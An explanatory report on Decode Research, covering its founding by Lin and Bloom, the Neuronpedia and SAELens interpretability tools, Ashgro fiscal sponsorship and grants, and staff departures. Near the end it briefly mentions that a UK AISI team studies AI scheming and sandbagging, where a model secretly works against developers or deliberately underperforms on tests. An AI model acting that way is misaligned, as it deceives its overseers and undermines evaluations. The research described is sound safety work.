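# Decode Research: founding, staff and nonprofit structure

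## Why was Decode Research founded, and by whom?

Decode Research is a small nonprofit project that maintains free, open-source tools for studying what happens inside AI models. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, and Joseph Bloom, a former data scientist, founded it in 2024. Its best-known tool is Neuronpedia, a website where researchers browse and test the internal parts of language models. According to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), Decode builds and operates the site. Decode also maintains SAELens, a software library for one of the field's main techniques.

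The Neuronpedia website is about a year older than Decode, so most of the reasons for founding Decode come from the website's history and from a practical problem that researchers ran into in early 2024.

### The technical background

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside an AI model by examining its internal computations. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe both scientific and practical aims, and hope that progress will provide more assurance about how AI systems behave. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can print them out, but they come without labels, and a single neuron (the unit that produces one such number) often responds to several unrelated things.

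A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite these activations in a more readable form. If x is the list of activations at one point in the model, the SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction the SAE has learned, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present at this point in the text. Training favours a close match and penalises large totals of f, so nearly all the f's are zero for any one word. Researchers call the directions features. Many features respond to a recognisable concept. Bloom gave his funders the examples of words that start with "M" and phrases associated with Northern England or Scotland.

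Researchers use a feature dashboard to find out what a feature responds to. The dashboard is a web page that shows the texts that most activate the feature, how often it is active and which output words it promotes. In March 2024, Lin and Bloom demonstrated one in *Announcing Neuronpedia* for feature 21474 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The feature's top examples seemed to be about Star Wars. They typed in a new sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine, and the feature activated on those names. Testing new text is useful because a feature that looks specific to Star Wars from its top examples may respond to science fiction in general.

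Making a dashboard for one feature is easy, but Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 Small contained about 295,000 features across twelve layers, and GPT-2 Small is tiny by the field's standards.

### Lin and the neuron game

Before Lin began working full-time on interpretability in 2023, he had founded several consumer apps, including a privacy startup, and his most popular app had passed a million downloads. Lin (2025) writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that Neuronpedia started that summer. The software index ecosyste.ms lists its code repository as created on 21 June 2023. William Saunders, a safety researcher, advised Lin informally.

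The site began as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. It drew on Neuroscope, a collection of neuron data by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, and on OpenAI's data and code from Bills et al. (2023). *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of what each neuron responds to, a method known as automatic interpretation, or auto-interp. Lin thought these explanations were poor and that people could improve on them, so he turned the site into a game. Players saw the texts that most activated a neuron, then voted for an existing explanation or wrote their own. A language model scored each new explanation by using it alone to predict where the neuron would activate.

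Lin paid about $0.24 for each score himself. In his LessWrong comments (*All of Johnny Lin's Comments + Replies*), he apologised to players for a daily cap of three new explanations and raised it to ten. The game later became a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop.

Lin said in 2025 that players had submitted over 10,000 explanations, and that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. In an earlier update on the funding site Manifund, Lin reported about 20,000 explanations and about 10,000 verifications. The larger number may include GPT-4's explanations, but Lin did not explain the difference. The comparison with GPT-4 depends on the automatic scoring, which used only the texts known to activate a neuron most strongly. Lin acknowledged that the game did not re-score old explanations when someone found a text that activated the neuron more strongly.

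People questioned from the start whether any of this helped research. Austin Chen of Manifund, who gave Lin an early grant, praised the website but admitted having little sense of whether it would be useful for AI safety. Another commenter, Anton Makiievskyi, enjoyed the game but could not see the use of naming neurons. Nanda and several players raised the deeper problem that many neurons have no single meaning to name. One player, Adele Lopez, suggested a notation for such neurons, giving the example of one that responds both to the letter c in the middle of a word and to the names of towns near Berlin. Lin agreed that the site would probably have to move beyond single neurons.

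### Bloom's route from biology

Bloom studied computational biology and statistics at the University of Melbourne, worked in a protein engineering lab, and then spent two years at a startup in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. In a September 2023 interview with his brother, *Joseph Bloom on choosing AI alignment over bio*, he traced his change of career to "dying with dignity", a bleak 2022 essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Until he read it, he had assumed that smarter people had the risks from AI under control. He spent two or three months choosing between AI safety and biosecurity, taking courses in both and writing out how an engineered pandemic might unfold. He concluded that the more likely biological disasters would not cause extinction and that those that could were unlikely, but he did not think the same was true of AI.

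He then worked as an independent researcher on decision transformers, models that choose actions by predicting the next step in a sequence of play, and helped maintain TransformerLens, a popular package for inspecting language models. The research went slowly. In a progress report on Manifund, Bloom told his funders that he could not claim to have "moved the needle" much on alignment or interpretability. He also said he had asked the two largest funders whether he could switch to SAEs. They agreed. He wrote his own library for training SAEs and joined MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors, where Nanda supervised him.

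### The change of direction in early 2024

The collaboration grew out of an unsolicited upload to Neuronpedia. When Bloom published his SAEs for GPT-2 Small, Lin generated data for about the first 3,000 features in each layer, uploaded it and told Bloom afterwards, adding "I hope you don't mind". Bloom replied that he was "super excited about what can be done here". The full set of about 295,000 dashboards followed.

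Lin soon closed the game. He later said it had addressed one facet of a specific research question, and that Neuronpedia began serving interpretability researchers in general "thanks to the direction of Joseph Bloom". Lin was already moving that way in 2023, when he told SAE researchers who tried the game that going beyond neurons was a high priority. Bloom brought a large set of features worth hosting and, as a working researcher, knew what to build next.

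*Announcing Neuronpedia* announced the change in March 2024. Lin was working full-time on engineering, design and product, with a year of funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, while Bloom supported him with "high-level direction and product management". In practice, Bloom tried out the tools in his own research, prioritized what to build, trained new SAEs and introduced Lin to other researchers, and Lin did the rest. A few weeks earlier, Lin had said on Manifund that he worked more than 70 hours a week and wrote all of the code.

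By then the site hosted more than 600,000 dashboards, including a set for SAEs that Connor Kissane and Robert Kryzanowski had trained. Users could also test features with their own text on its live servers. GPT-3.5-Turbo generated the site's automatic explanations, which Lin and Bloom conceded were "not currently amazing". They justified the site by saying that engineering had become an obstacle to research. Every group that trained an SAE had to produce, store and search its own dashboards, and a researcher without engineers might not be able to.

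Lin and Bloom compared their plan with the shared databases in which biologists keep genes, proteins and traits. Bloom's background probably influenced the comparison. He had told his funders that SAEs are to neural networks "as DNA sequencing is to cell biology", and he later recalled in a forum comment that biology needed a human genome project because no single group could afford the work alone.

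This is a persuasive argument for pooling cost and effort, but a weaker guide to how long the data will stay useful. Biologists can use a reference genome for decades, whereas an SAE describes only one model, as Bloom pointed out, and developers replace their models often. SAEs also did not yet pass a test that Bloom described. If a biologist sequences an organism's DNA, prints it and stitches it back in, the organism should live, but when researchers replaced a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model got worse. Lin and Bloom expected to discard many of their tools, and counted it as success if Neuronpedia kept making itself obsolete.

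### Dating the founding

Lin and Bloom did not use the name Decode in the March 2024 announcement. No founding announcement by either of them has been found, though one may exist on social media, so the founding date has to be inferred from other evidence.

An early use of the name is in a Manifund funding request, *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, from "Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Johnny Lin of Decode Research". The money was for dashboards of Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind published in the summer of 2024. Lin wrote in the discussion that Gemma Scope was already public, so the discussion took place that summer at the earliest. The name was established by January 2025, when Sharkey and colleagues listed Bloom under Decode Research and Neuronpedia's policy of 13 January named Decode as the site's operator.

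Mid-2024 is the best estimate for when Decode Research was founded, but the evidence does not support naming a month. According to MATS's *Summer 2024*, a summary of that season's cohort, one unnamed scholar "co-founded Decode Research, a new AI safety organization". MATS's *Joseph Bloom* prints the same summary beneath Bloom's biography, but places him in the MATS 5.0 cohort, which ran in early 2024. The summary also appears in MATS's *Michael Pearce*, about a different fellow, so its presence on Bloom's page is not separate evidence about Bloom. MATS's *Winter 2024*, the summary of the earlier cohort, does not mention Decode. MATS may have credited Bloom's organisation to the season in which it appeared, or the scholar may be someone else.

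Bloom says in his forum profile that he cofounded Decode, but he doesn't give a date or name a partner. The evidence that Lin helped found it is indirect. He created Neuronpedia, remained its main contributor, and is named with Bloom in the Manifund request.

### An AI safety organisation?

In March 2024 Lin and Bloom wrote that Neuronpedia "is not an AI safety organization". They said they were testing whether the site could speed up valuable research, and might become more ambitious "if and when it makes sense". Bloom later called Decode an "AI Safety Research Infrastructure Org", and MATS called it an AI safety organisation.

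These descriptions conflict less than they seem to. The denial was about a website whose makers had not yet shown that it helped anyone. Bloom's phrase is the most exact, since Decode supplies tools to safety researchers. MATS had a reason to prefer the grander label because it was listing its own fellows' achievements. Lin did change how he presented the work, however. In 2024 he and Bloom offered a hypothesis about research speed, and a year later Lin justified the same work by its effect on the future of humanity.

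### The mission and the 0.01% argument

Lin set out the mission in March 2025, and Decode's donation page, *Decode*, repeats it almost word for word. Lin reasons that advanced AI might turn out to be "naturally aligned" with human interests, but there is no benefit in assuming so. Neuronpedia therefore exists to speed up understanding of AI models, to give people a better chance of aligning them once they become powerful. Lin argues that if this raises the probability of a good outcome "by even 0.01%", the expected value is a great many present and future lives.

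Lin's arithmetic is correct. If a bad outcome would kill the roughly eight billion people now alive, reducing its probability by 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 lives in expectation, before counting future generations. The weak point is the 0.01% itself, which Lin introduces with an "if" and does not estimate. Several things would have to go right to reach it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the outcome depends on how well people understand the insides of AI models. In that case, Neuronpedia would need to lower the probability of the bad outcome by one percentage point more than the tools that laboratories and universities would have built without it.

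There is some evidence that the site saves researchers time. Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski had trained transcoders, a relative of SAEs, and Lin put up about 22,000 dashboards for them. Dunefsky thanked him for doing it so quickly, and Nanda called it "insanely fast". It is much less certain that faster work on SAEs leads to safer AI. A reader of the 2024 announcement asked whether SAEs might reveal patterns in the training text instead of the workings of the network. Bloom cited an experiment in which Anthropic trained SAEs on a model with random weights and got noticeably different features, but he did not consider the question settled. He and Lin called themselves "cautiously optimistic" about SAEs, and argued that if the method was a dead end, their work should help the field find out sooner.

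Lin and Bloom accepted in 2024 that such research might also do harm by helping someone build more powerful AI that is poorly aligned. They judged that the benefits were greater, and promised to consult other researchers before being the first to publish a new technique. The 2025 argument does not include this risk, although a harm of 0.01% would be as hard to detect as a benefit of 0.01% and would cancel it out.

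The argument also doesn't help a donor choose between projects, because one could claim a 0.01% improvement for almost any safety project. Examples of research that Neuronpedia made possible or sped up would be more informative. In early 2024, Lin proposed on Manifund to collect them in two technical notes, due in July and October, each with three case studies of how the site had accelerated research. He does not mention them in his 2025 statement of the mission.

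## How is Decode Research related to Neuronpedia and SAELens?

Decode's two tools each began as a founder's personal project. Lin built the Neuronpedia website, Bloom wrote the code that became SAELens, and Decode now maintains both. Programmers use SAELens to train SAEs and to load ones that other people have published. Neuronpedia lets anyone view, search and test the resulting features in a web browser.

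### Who owns and runs the tools

Decode has operated Neuronpedia since at least January 2025, the date of the site's privacy policy. The homepage, however, makes Decode look like a funder. It lists Neuronpedia as "supported by" Decode, Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, Anthropic and other backers, and its suggested citation names Lin as the sole author.

The privacy policy is the better guide because it is meant to tell users who handles their data, and later posts on the site's blog are consistent with it. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) calls SAELens "Decode's library" and says that SAELens and Neuronpedia "are the same organization". David Chanin, the first author, develops SAELens.

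The code is more scattered. According to ecosyste.ms, Neuronpedia's code was still in Lin's personal account on GitHub, a code-hosting site, in April 2026. SAELens started in Bloom's personal account, and the project's suggested citation, *SAELens* (Bloom and Chanin, 2024), gave that address. SAELens's documentation was still under Bloom's name in July 2025.

SAELens moved to Decode's account in late October 2025, according to Decode Research's *Releases* (2025), the library's change log. The version of 22 October has no sign of a move. On 27 October the developers updated the web addresses "for new repo", and the next day they changed the publisher on PyPI, the index Python programmers install packages from. The log does not include a reason for the move. In November, SAELens was the only public project in the account.

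A third tool, SAEDashboard, turns SAEs into dashboards for Neuronpedia. The suggested citation for *SAEDashboard* (2024) lists Decode Research as the author, but Bloom's account has continued to release new versions. The account that holds a tool therefore doesn't reliably show who is responsible for it. Account ownership also matters less than it would for commercial software, because all three tools have the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and reuse the code. The owner of an account mainly controls which version people get by default.

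### One SAE's path through the tools

Neuronpedia's instructions for developers use a set of SAEs that Chanin trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Each SAE has about 32,000 features, of which about 40 are active at any point in a text.

In the first stage, SAELens runs text through Gemma, collects the activations at one layer and trains the SAE to reconstruct them. The researcher then uploads the SAE to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and adds an entry to SAELens's list of published SAEs. The entry records the model, the layer and the Neuronpedia address where the dashboards will appear. According to Decode Research's *SAELens* documentation, anyone can then load the SAE with a single command. Researchers who want to study an existing SAE can skip the training and start by loading it.

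In the second stage, SAEDashboard runs the model and the SAE over fresh text. The example uses 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), or about 3.1 million tokens. The program records how strongly each feature responds at each token and builds the dashboards from the results. This takes half an hour to a few hours for one SAE. Larger jobs need far more computing. Neuronpedia used 238,145 passages of 512 tokens, or about 122 million tokens, for one SAE on Gemma 3 27B, a bigger and newer model.

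The researcher then converts the files to Neuronpedia's format and has to contact Lin to get them onto the public site. Neuronpedia's *Upload Your SAEs* instead offers a short form, with a reply within 72 hours, and describes the process as "somewhat manual".

Next, a language model labels each feature by auto-interp. The labels depend a lot on which model writes them. For one feature in Bloom's GPT-2 Small SAEs, Neuronpedia shows the label "verbs related to movement or change of location" from GPT-3.5 Turbo, while GPT-4o mini wrote that the feature responds to the word "drift" and its variations. The feature should respond to "walked" under the first label but not the second, so a user can compare them by typing in a sentence with that word. Users can also vote for a label or write their own, and Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* describes an automatic score of up to 100 for some labels.

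Decode has worked on the method for labelling features. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, points out that some features predict the next word and have little to do with the word they respond to. The older method labelled one such feature "citation numbers". Lin's new method also gave the language model a list of the tokens that came right after the strongest responses. For this feature, every token on the list was "8", and the new label was "say 8". Lin expected the method to miss subtle patterns that extend over long passages, though he had not yet found an example.

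Once the dashboards are online, users can search the labels by meaning, or enter a sentence and see which features respond to it most. They can also steer the model. In the notation of the previous section, x is the list of activations and d is a feature's direction. Steering replaces x with

x + s·d

where s is a strength that the user chooses. The model then continues writing with the altered activations. Steering tests something that a dashboard cannot. A dashboard shows that a feature is active when the text is about drifting, but only an intervention can show whether the feature makes the model write about drifting. It is also more expensive to offer. Decode pays to compute a dashboard once, whereas live testing and steering need a separate running server for each model.

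### The Gemma Scope dashboards

Decode took on a much larger version of this work for Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs. DeepMind trained the SAEs, and Decode was to make 40 million dashboards and explain each feature with auto-interp. When it sought funding on Manifund, Decode had generated about 20% of the dashboards, or roughly eight million.

The request covered only computing. Lin, Bloom and their colleague Curt Tigges wrote that they expected to be "cost-neutral" and to spend all the money on dashboards and explanations. They had other funding, but not for this task. Nanda had suggested that they apply and expected to pay for at least part of the work. Chen also supported the grant, but found the application "a bit sparse" and asked them to post links to the data when they finished. Lin replied that he had held back details in case Google DeepMind did not want them public.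 He added some details and promised an update when the work was finished.

No such update follows in the discussion, so we have to judge from the site's size whether Decode reached 40 million. In March 2024 Neuronpedia had about 600,000 dashboards. A year later Lin reported more than 60 million features and more than 50 million explanations. The site probably could not have grown that much unless Decode had completed most of the Gemma Scope job, but the totals also include other collections, and Lin did not break them down.

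Gemma Scope 2, the larger sequel, covers ten Gemma 3 models. In January 2026, Chanin and colleagues wrote that it had more than 64 million features. Many dashboards and labels were already online, and the group expected to finish the rest by 14 February and announce this in the next blog post. That post came out in April without the announcement.

### SAEBench

People at Decode have also helped measure how good SAEs are. Researchers usually judge an SAE by how closely it reconstructs the activations and how few features it needs. These measures are easy to compute but don't show whether the SAE is useful. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) tested more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures, including how interpretable the features are, how well they separate different concepts and how well they work for removing knowledge from a model.

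SAEBench found that improvements on the usual measures did not reliably make SAEs more useful. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small sets of features inside larger ones, did slightly worse than other types on those measures but much better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew as the SAEs got larger.

SAEBench was a joint project whose two lead authors, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, were outside collaborators. Lin, Tigges, Bloom and Chanin were four of its fifteen authors, and Neuronpedia hosts the interactive results.

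### The open-source release

Neuronpedia was free to use from the start, but Lin did not publish its code until March 2025. He explained that the database design had been changing week to week and that preparing the code for other people took a lot of work. About two months before the release, he paused most new development to clean up the code.

His main reason was that Decode's engineers had time for only so many collaborations. Each time researchers brought a new method to Neuronpedia, Decode had to build support for it and check the details with them. With open code, researchers could write the technical part themselves and leave the interface to Decode. They could also run private copies of the site with their own models and data.

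Lin also released the data, more than four terabytes covering eleven models, with over three billion recorded activations. This makes the field less dependent on Decode, because another group could rebuild much of the site if Decode closed, though that group would still have to pay for the servers.

Lin called poor documentation and structure the "biggest risk" of the release, and expected Decode to keep doing most of the work on collaborations in the near term. He seems to have been right. In June 2025 he thanked three outside contributors and apologised for a backlog of code waiting for review, so engineering time was still short after the release. In April 2026 the instructions for users to add their own dashboards were still marked "under construction".

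### What if SAEs are a poor method?

Much of this work would lose its value if SAEs turned out not to explain models well. Lin and Bloom said in 2024 that their tools would help the field find out sooner, for instance by comparing SAEs with other techniques. They have partly kept that promise. SAEBench tests SAEs, though it mainly compares them with each other. Neuronpedia also hosts AxBench, a Stanford project on steering subtitled "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". Lin added a new kind of page to the site for it.

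They have also responded by supporting more methods. The first major addition, in June 2025, was circuit tracing, Neuronpedia's first collaboration with Anthropic. A user enters a prompt and gets an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led the model to its next word and how they influenced one another. Users had made almost 5,000 graphs by the time Lin announced the tool. Circuit tracing only partly avoids the objection, because the features in the graphs come from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs.

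Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic developed and Neuronpedia added in 2026, use one model to translate activations directly into English and a second that tries to recover the activations from the English. The closer the recovered activations are to the originals, the better the translation scores. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, warn that the translations can be confabulated. They also had the first model translate SAE features and sometimes got reasonable labels, but wrote that "we (Decode) have no idea why this (sometimes) works".

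In July 2026 Neuronpedia added the Jacobian Lens, another Anthropic method, which lists words for concepts that a model is using but has not written down. Its example is asking Qwen, a Chinese open model, how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Qwen answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and "spiders" is at the top of the lens's list. The site offered ready-made lenses for 36 models that month.

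Anthropic researchers invented all three of these methods, and Decode made them available to people outside the company. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes how OpenAI and OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University, have worked with Neuronpedia in the same way.

In August 2026 Decode released its own software, interp-engine, which does not depend on any one method. Lin (2026) writes in *Introducing* that it now runs all of Neuronpedia's live tools. It reads and alters activations at 34 standard points inside a model, and the points have the same names in every type of model. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open model, Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Transformers, a widely used library. He checked interp-engine's output against other programs on more than 50 models and found errors in some of those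 programs.

The index of Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, lists an October post about an improved Jacobian Lens and a project with the MIT Media Lab. On 9 November 2026 the site added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, a much larger version of what Lin started with in 2023. The same post introduced ICA Lens, which uses an older statistical technique to find meaningful directions in activations. *ICA Lens* recommends trying this method before "costly learned dictionaries such as large SAEs".

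Neuronpedia could now continue if SAEs failed, but SAELens is more exposed because its whole purpose is training and studying them. Chanin responded in 2026 by adding SynthSAEBench to the library to make SAEs easier to test. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so researchers can't check whether an SAE has found them. SynthSAEBench instead provides about 16,000 artificial features that are already known. Researchers are also still working on SAEs. Neuronpedia reported a "surge" of outside contributions to SAELens in July 2026, and during the year it added SAEs for several new models, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4.

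## In what sense is it a nonprofit, and who pays for it?

Decode Research counts as a nonprofit because it is a project of Ashgro Inc., a US charity that takes in AI safety projects and handles their money. Neuronpedia's January 2025 privacy policy names Ashgro as the site's fiscal sponsor, and Decode's donation page, *Decode*, still listed the project as "hosted at Ashgro Inc" in October 2025. Ashgro is a 501(c)(3) public charity, so it is exempt from federal income tax and can receive tax-deductible donations and most foundation grants. Fiscal sponsorship lets Decode benefit from that status without setting up its own charity.

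A web search found no sign that Decode has since incorporated or gained its own tax exemption, but a state or federal registry could hold a record that the search missed. Such a change can show up in grant listings, as it did for Timaeus, a research group that Ashgro also sponsored. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for donors such as the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, lists Ashgro as the charity receiving Timaeus's 2024 grant and Timaeus Research Inc. as the recipient in 2025. Decode's only entry is from 2024 and lists Ashgro as the charity.

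When Neuronpedia was still a game, Lin introduced it on the Effective Altruism Forum and offered equity in exchange for investment, though he doubted that an AI safety game would "beat the S&P 500". By January 2025, the site's policy was that it had no advertising and no plans to make money.

### How the money reaches Decode

If a donor gives $10,000 through Decode's donation page, the legal recipient is Ashgro, so the donor may be able to deduct the gift from taxable income. Ashgro then takes a fee, which according to its *FAQs* is typically 5% to 10% of a project's revenue, depending on the project's size, complexity and number of employees. Decode's own rate is not public, but it would have $9,500 of the gift left to spend at 5% and $9,000 at 10%.

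Ashgro holds the remaining money for Decode, whose leaders can check the balance in an online portal. It also does the accounting, tax and legal work and, according to an Ashgro job advertisement, handles expenses and staff administration. Decode's employees still pay ordinary income tax on their salaries.

Ashgro generally offers "Model A" sponsorship, in which a project legally becomes part of the sponsor and the project's leader becomes the sponsor's employee. Decode presumably has this arrangement, though its contract is not public. If so, "Decode Research" is the name of a project inside Ashgro, and Ashgro is the legal party to its grants and contracts.

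Sponsorship suits a small team because donor-advised funds and private foundations often give only to public charities, and setting up a charity takes time and money. In early 2024 Lin was already doing all of Neuronpedia's administration himself. Ashgro also recommends sponsorship for projects that may be temporary, which fits Lin and Bloom's hope that Neuronpedia would keep making itself obsolete.

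The fee increases as a project's budget grows. On the $250,000 annual budget Lin proposed in 2024, it would be between $12,500 and $25,000. Ashgro's projects must also follow the rules for charities, which forbid supporting political candidates and limit lobbying. Those rules should matter little to a group that makes research software.

The greater drawback for outsiders is reduced transparency. Most US charities file a public tax return each year, Form 990, which lists their income, spending and highest salaries. Ashgro files one return for all its projects, and a sponsored project like Decode files none. Cause IQ, a database of US nonprofits, summarizes Ashgro's return for 2023. Ashgro's revenue that year was $2,104,518, up from $75,000 in 2022, the year it was formed. The summary describes three projects in some detail and names six others in one line. That return predates Decode, but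 if later ones follow the same pattern, they will not show how much Decode received or what it paid its staff.

A sponsored project also depends on its sponsor keeping its registrations current. Decode gives its location as San Francisco, and in January 2025 Cause IQ listed Ashgro's California charity registration as delinquent, with the status "May Not Operate or Solicit for Charitable Purposes". California generally uses this label for charities with late or missing filings or fees, and Ashgro may have resolved the problem since. Cause IQ still listed Ashgro as eligible to receive tax-deductible donations, so the problem was with its state registration, not its federal exemption. Donors can check the current status in California's public registry.

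### Grants before Decode existed

Lin and Bloom first raised money separately. In July 2023 Lin received $2,500 for Neuronpedia through Manifund, which gives budgets to individual "regrantors" to award on their own judgement. Chen made the grant from his budget to reward Lin for the working website he had already built. He estimated the engineering would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 at market rates. Lin's transaction history shows that he withdrew the money from a personal account.

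Soon afterwards, Lin confirmed that Effective Ventures, a charity in the effective altruism movement, had approved him for $25,000. This was probably the three-month grant from "an EA fund" that he mentioned when he released the game. Effective Ventures was the fiscal sponsor of at least one such fund, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), according to Linch Zhang, an LTFF manager.

Manifund also credits its regrantors with giving Bloom $25,000 in July 2023, about half of what he raised on the site. His transaction history shows a total of $51,400, from two donations of $25,000 and several small ones. He reported a further six months of funding from another programme, Lightspeed Grants. An award table from the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $52,000 for "Bloom's Trajectory Models Study" through Lightspeed. The LTFF also gave $50,000 in June 2023 so that Jay Bailey, a former software engineer,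 could work on Bloom's project for six months.

Bloom's backers funded him to research decision transformers, which he studied before switching to SAEs. Decode did not exist yet, but their money supported him while he wrote the code that became SAELens. In 2026 Manifund presented the grants to Lin and Bloom as one of its early successes. It was raising money for more regranting at the time, so it had a reason to emphasise its role.

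Lin's money ran out on 9 February 2024, and he began paying for the site himself. In a funding request on Manifund, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, he said he needed $250,000 for one year, of which about $90,000 would go on taxes. Each month he expected to spend $3,000 to $5,000 on servers and databases, about $3,000 on contractors and other help, and the remaining $5,000 to $7,000 on living costs. He called this close to the minimum and said $500,000 would be ideal.

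He had also just applied to the LTFF and to OpenAI. The LTFF provided the year of funding that Lin and Bloom mentioned in *Announcing Neuronpedia* without giving the amount. Zhang's list of the fund's grants from May 2023 to April 2024 does not name Lin or Neuronpedia, but many of the recipients are anonymous, so the list does not contradict their account.

OpenAI's money came from its *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme for research on making superhuman AI safe, including interpretability. Manifund lists the programme among Neuronpedia's later donors. The amount isn't public, and neither is the date, so the award may have come before or after Lin and Bloom founded Decode.

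### Funding for Decode

The best-documented grant to Decode is from Jaan Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $133,000 for "General support of Decode Research", with Ashgro as the receiving charity. Decode can spend general support on any of its work.

The fund's assessors arrived at this figure by estimating how much good each additional sum would do at each organisation. They worked in a main group and two specialised groups, which focused on fairness and freedom. Decode received $86,000 from the main group's recommendation and nothing from the specialised groups. The other $47,000 came from averaging the estimates of all the assessors.

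The $20,000 in brackets beside Decode's total is an advance that Decode received before the assessors had finished, and it is part of the $133,000. This is clear from another Ashgro project, AI Safety Info, which had a recommendation of $47,000 and an advance of $60,000. The fund's full table lists that project's award as $60,000, not the combined $107,000.

Decode almost certainly received the grant, although the announcement only lists recommendations and the fund warned that some grants might not go ahead. Manifund counts the fund among Neuronpedia's donors, and Lin thanked it in March 2025. But $133,000 would have covered only about half the annual budget Lin had proposed when he was the only person working full-time on the site. Decode had at least three people by the time it sought money for the Gemma Scope dashboards, so it must have had other funding too.

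The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no award to Decode or Neuronpedia in 2025 or in its main 2026 round. Its table includes only successful applications, so it doesn't show whether Decode applied. The fund planned three themed rounds in 2026, and more awards may appear later.

Decode has also received support from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which Lin thanked in March 2025. The amount and purpose are not public. Decode sought two grants on Manifund, one to compute the Gemma Scope dashboards and another, *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research projects*, which supported Chanin's work. Small donations seem to have provided little of its funding. The only donor named on Decode's donation page in October 2025 was Chanin.

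As of October 2026, Neuronpedia's homepage lists Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, as supporters. Lin named neither in his March 2025 acknowledgements, so their support probably began later, although he was naming only especially important contributors and may have left out smaller ones. The homepage does not give amounts or dates, or specify whether Anthropic gave money or something else, such as computing credits.

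EA Funds has announced that its LTFF, one of Neuronpedia's early funders, is closing and that a new Transformative AI Fund is starting with about $1 million. By 2024, the LTFF had already become stricter about interpretability grants because its managers thought other funders were giving the field more attention. Anthropic's support for Neuronpedia is one example of that attention, but it also raises a question about Neuronpedia's independence.

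### Anthropic as funder and collaborator

Anthropic supports Neuronpedia, and Anthropic's researchers publish their tools on the site. Neuronpedia avoids the most obvious conflict of interest because it does not have to judge Anthropic's products. Its homepage lists no Anthropic models, because the site's tools need a copy of the model and Anthropic does not release copies of Claude. A conflict is more likely over which research methods get Decode's limited engineering time and the best places on the site.

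Anthropic's work is prominent on Neuronpedia's homepage. In October 2026, five of the nine featured projects came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme for outside researchers. Anthropic publishes a great deal of interpretability research that suits the site, so this alone is not evidence that funding led to the prominence. Google DeepMind, which is not among the named supporters, had two featured projects. Neuronpedia also hosts work from OpenAI, Alibaba and several universities, and in January 2026 it announced new collaborations with Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the same post.

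Decode has also pointed out problems with Anthropic's methods, as Lin and Chanin did with natural language autoencoders. There is no publicly known case of Decode hiding such problems or turning away a rival's tool to please Anthropic, either of which would be evidence of influence.

A developer can also influence Decode without paying it, because Decode needs early access to new research. As a minor example, Lin was initially cautious about Google DeepMind's wishes in the Gemma Scope funding request.

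Neuronpedia's homepage, its privacy policy and Decode's donation page contain no policy on conflicts of interest or on what funders may ask for. Ashgro's published rules cover politics and lobbying, but not which research to host. The open code and data offer some protection if Decode removes something under pressure, but not if it gives one company's tools priority. Publishing the size and terms of Anthropic's support would help outsiders judge these risks, since Decode could more easily refuse a request from a company that paid for 5% of its budget than from one that paid for half.

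## Who has worked there, and what changed when people left?

In 2024 Decode Research had at least three people: Johnny Lin, Joseph Bloom and Curt Tigges. Bloom and Tigges had left by late 2025. Lin stayed and now leads the work on Neuronpedia. David Chanin, who had helped maintain SAELens since 2024, now leads the work on it.

A search found no staff list or payroll figures, and in November 2025 Decode Research's GitHub account showed no public members. Funding requests are the best evidence of who belonged to the organisation, because applicants describe their own team in them. Software credits are weaker evidence because they can include contributors Decode never employed.

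### The founders

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and awards grants through Manifund, called Lin "the co-founder" in a comment on Manifund's site. The comment is the most direct public evidence that Lin helped start Decode. Lin still runs Neuronpedia.

Bloom is now Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models. His team studies how well people can monitor and audit AI systems, and how to prevent or detect scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' aims. The team has published research on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Bloom writes that the team also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

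Bloom probably moved in early 2025. A paper from January 2025 still lists him at Decode, but authors often give the affiliation they had when they did the work. On 31 March, Lin thanked him in a list of important contributors where everyone else was an outside adviser or funder. Tigges, who probably still worked at Decode, was not on the list, which suggests that Lin was thanking people outside the team. There is firmer evidence that Bloom had moved by September 2025. By then, he, Taylor and colleagues had published early results on sandbagging as institute staff in *White Box Control at UK AISI*.

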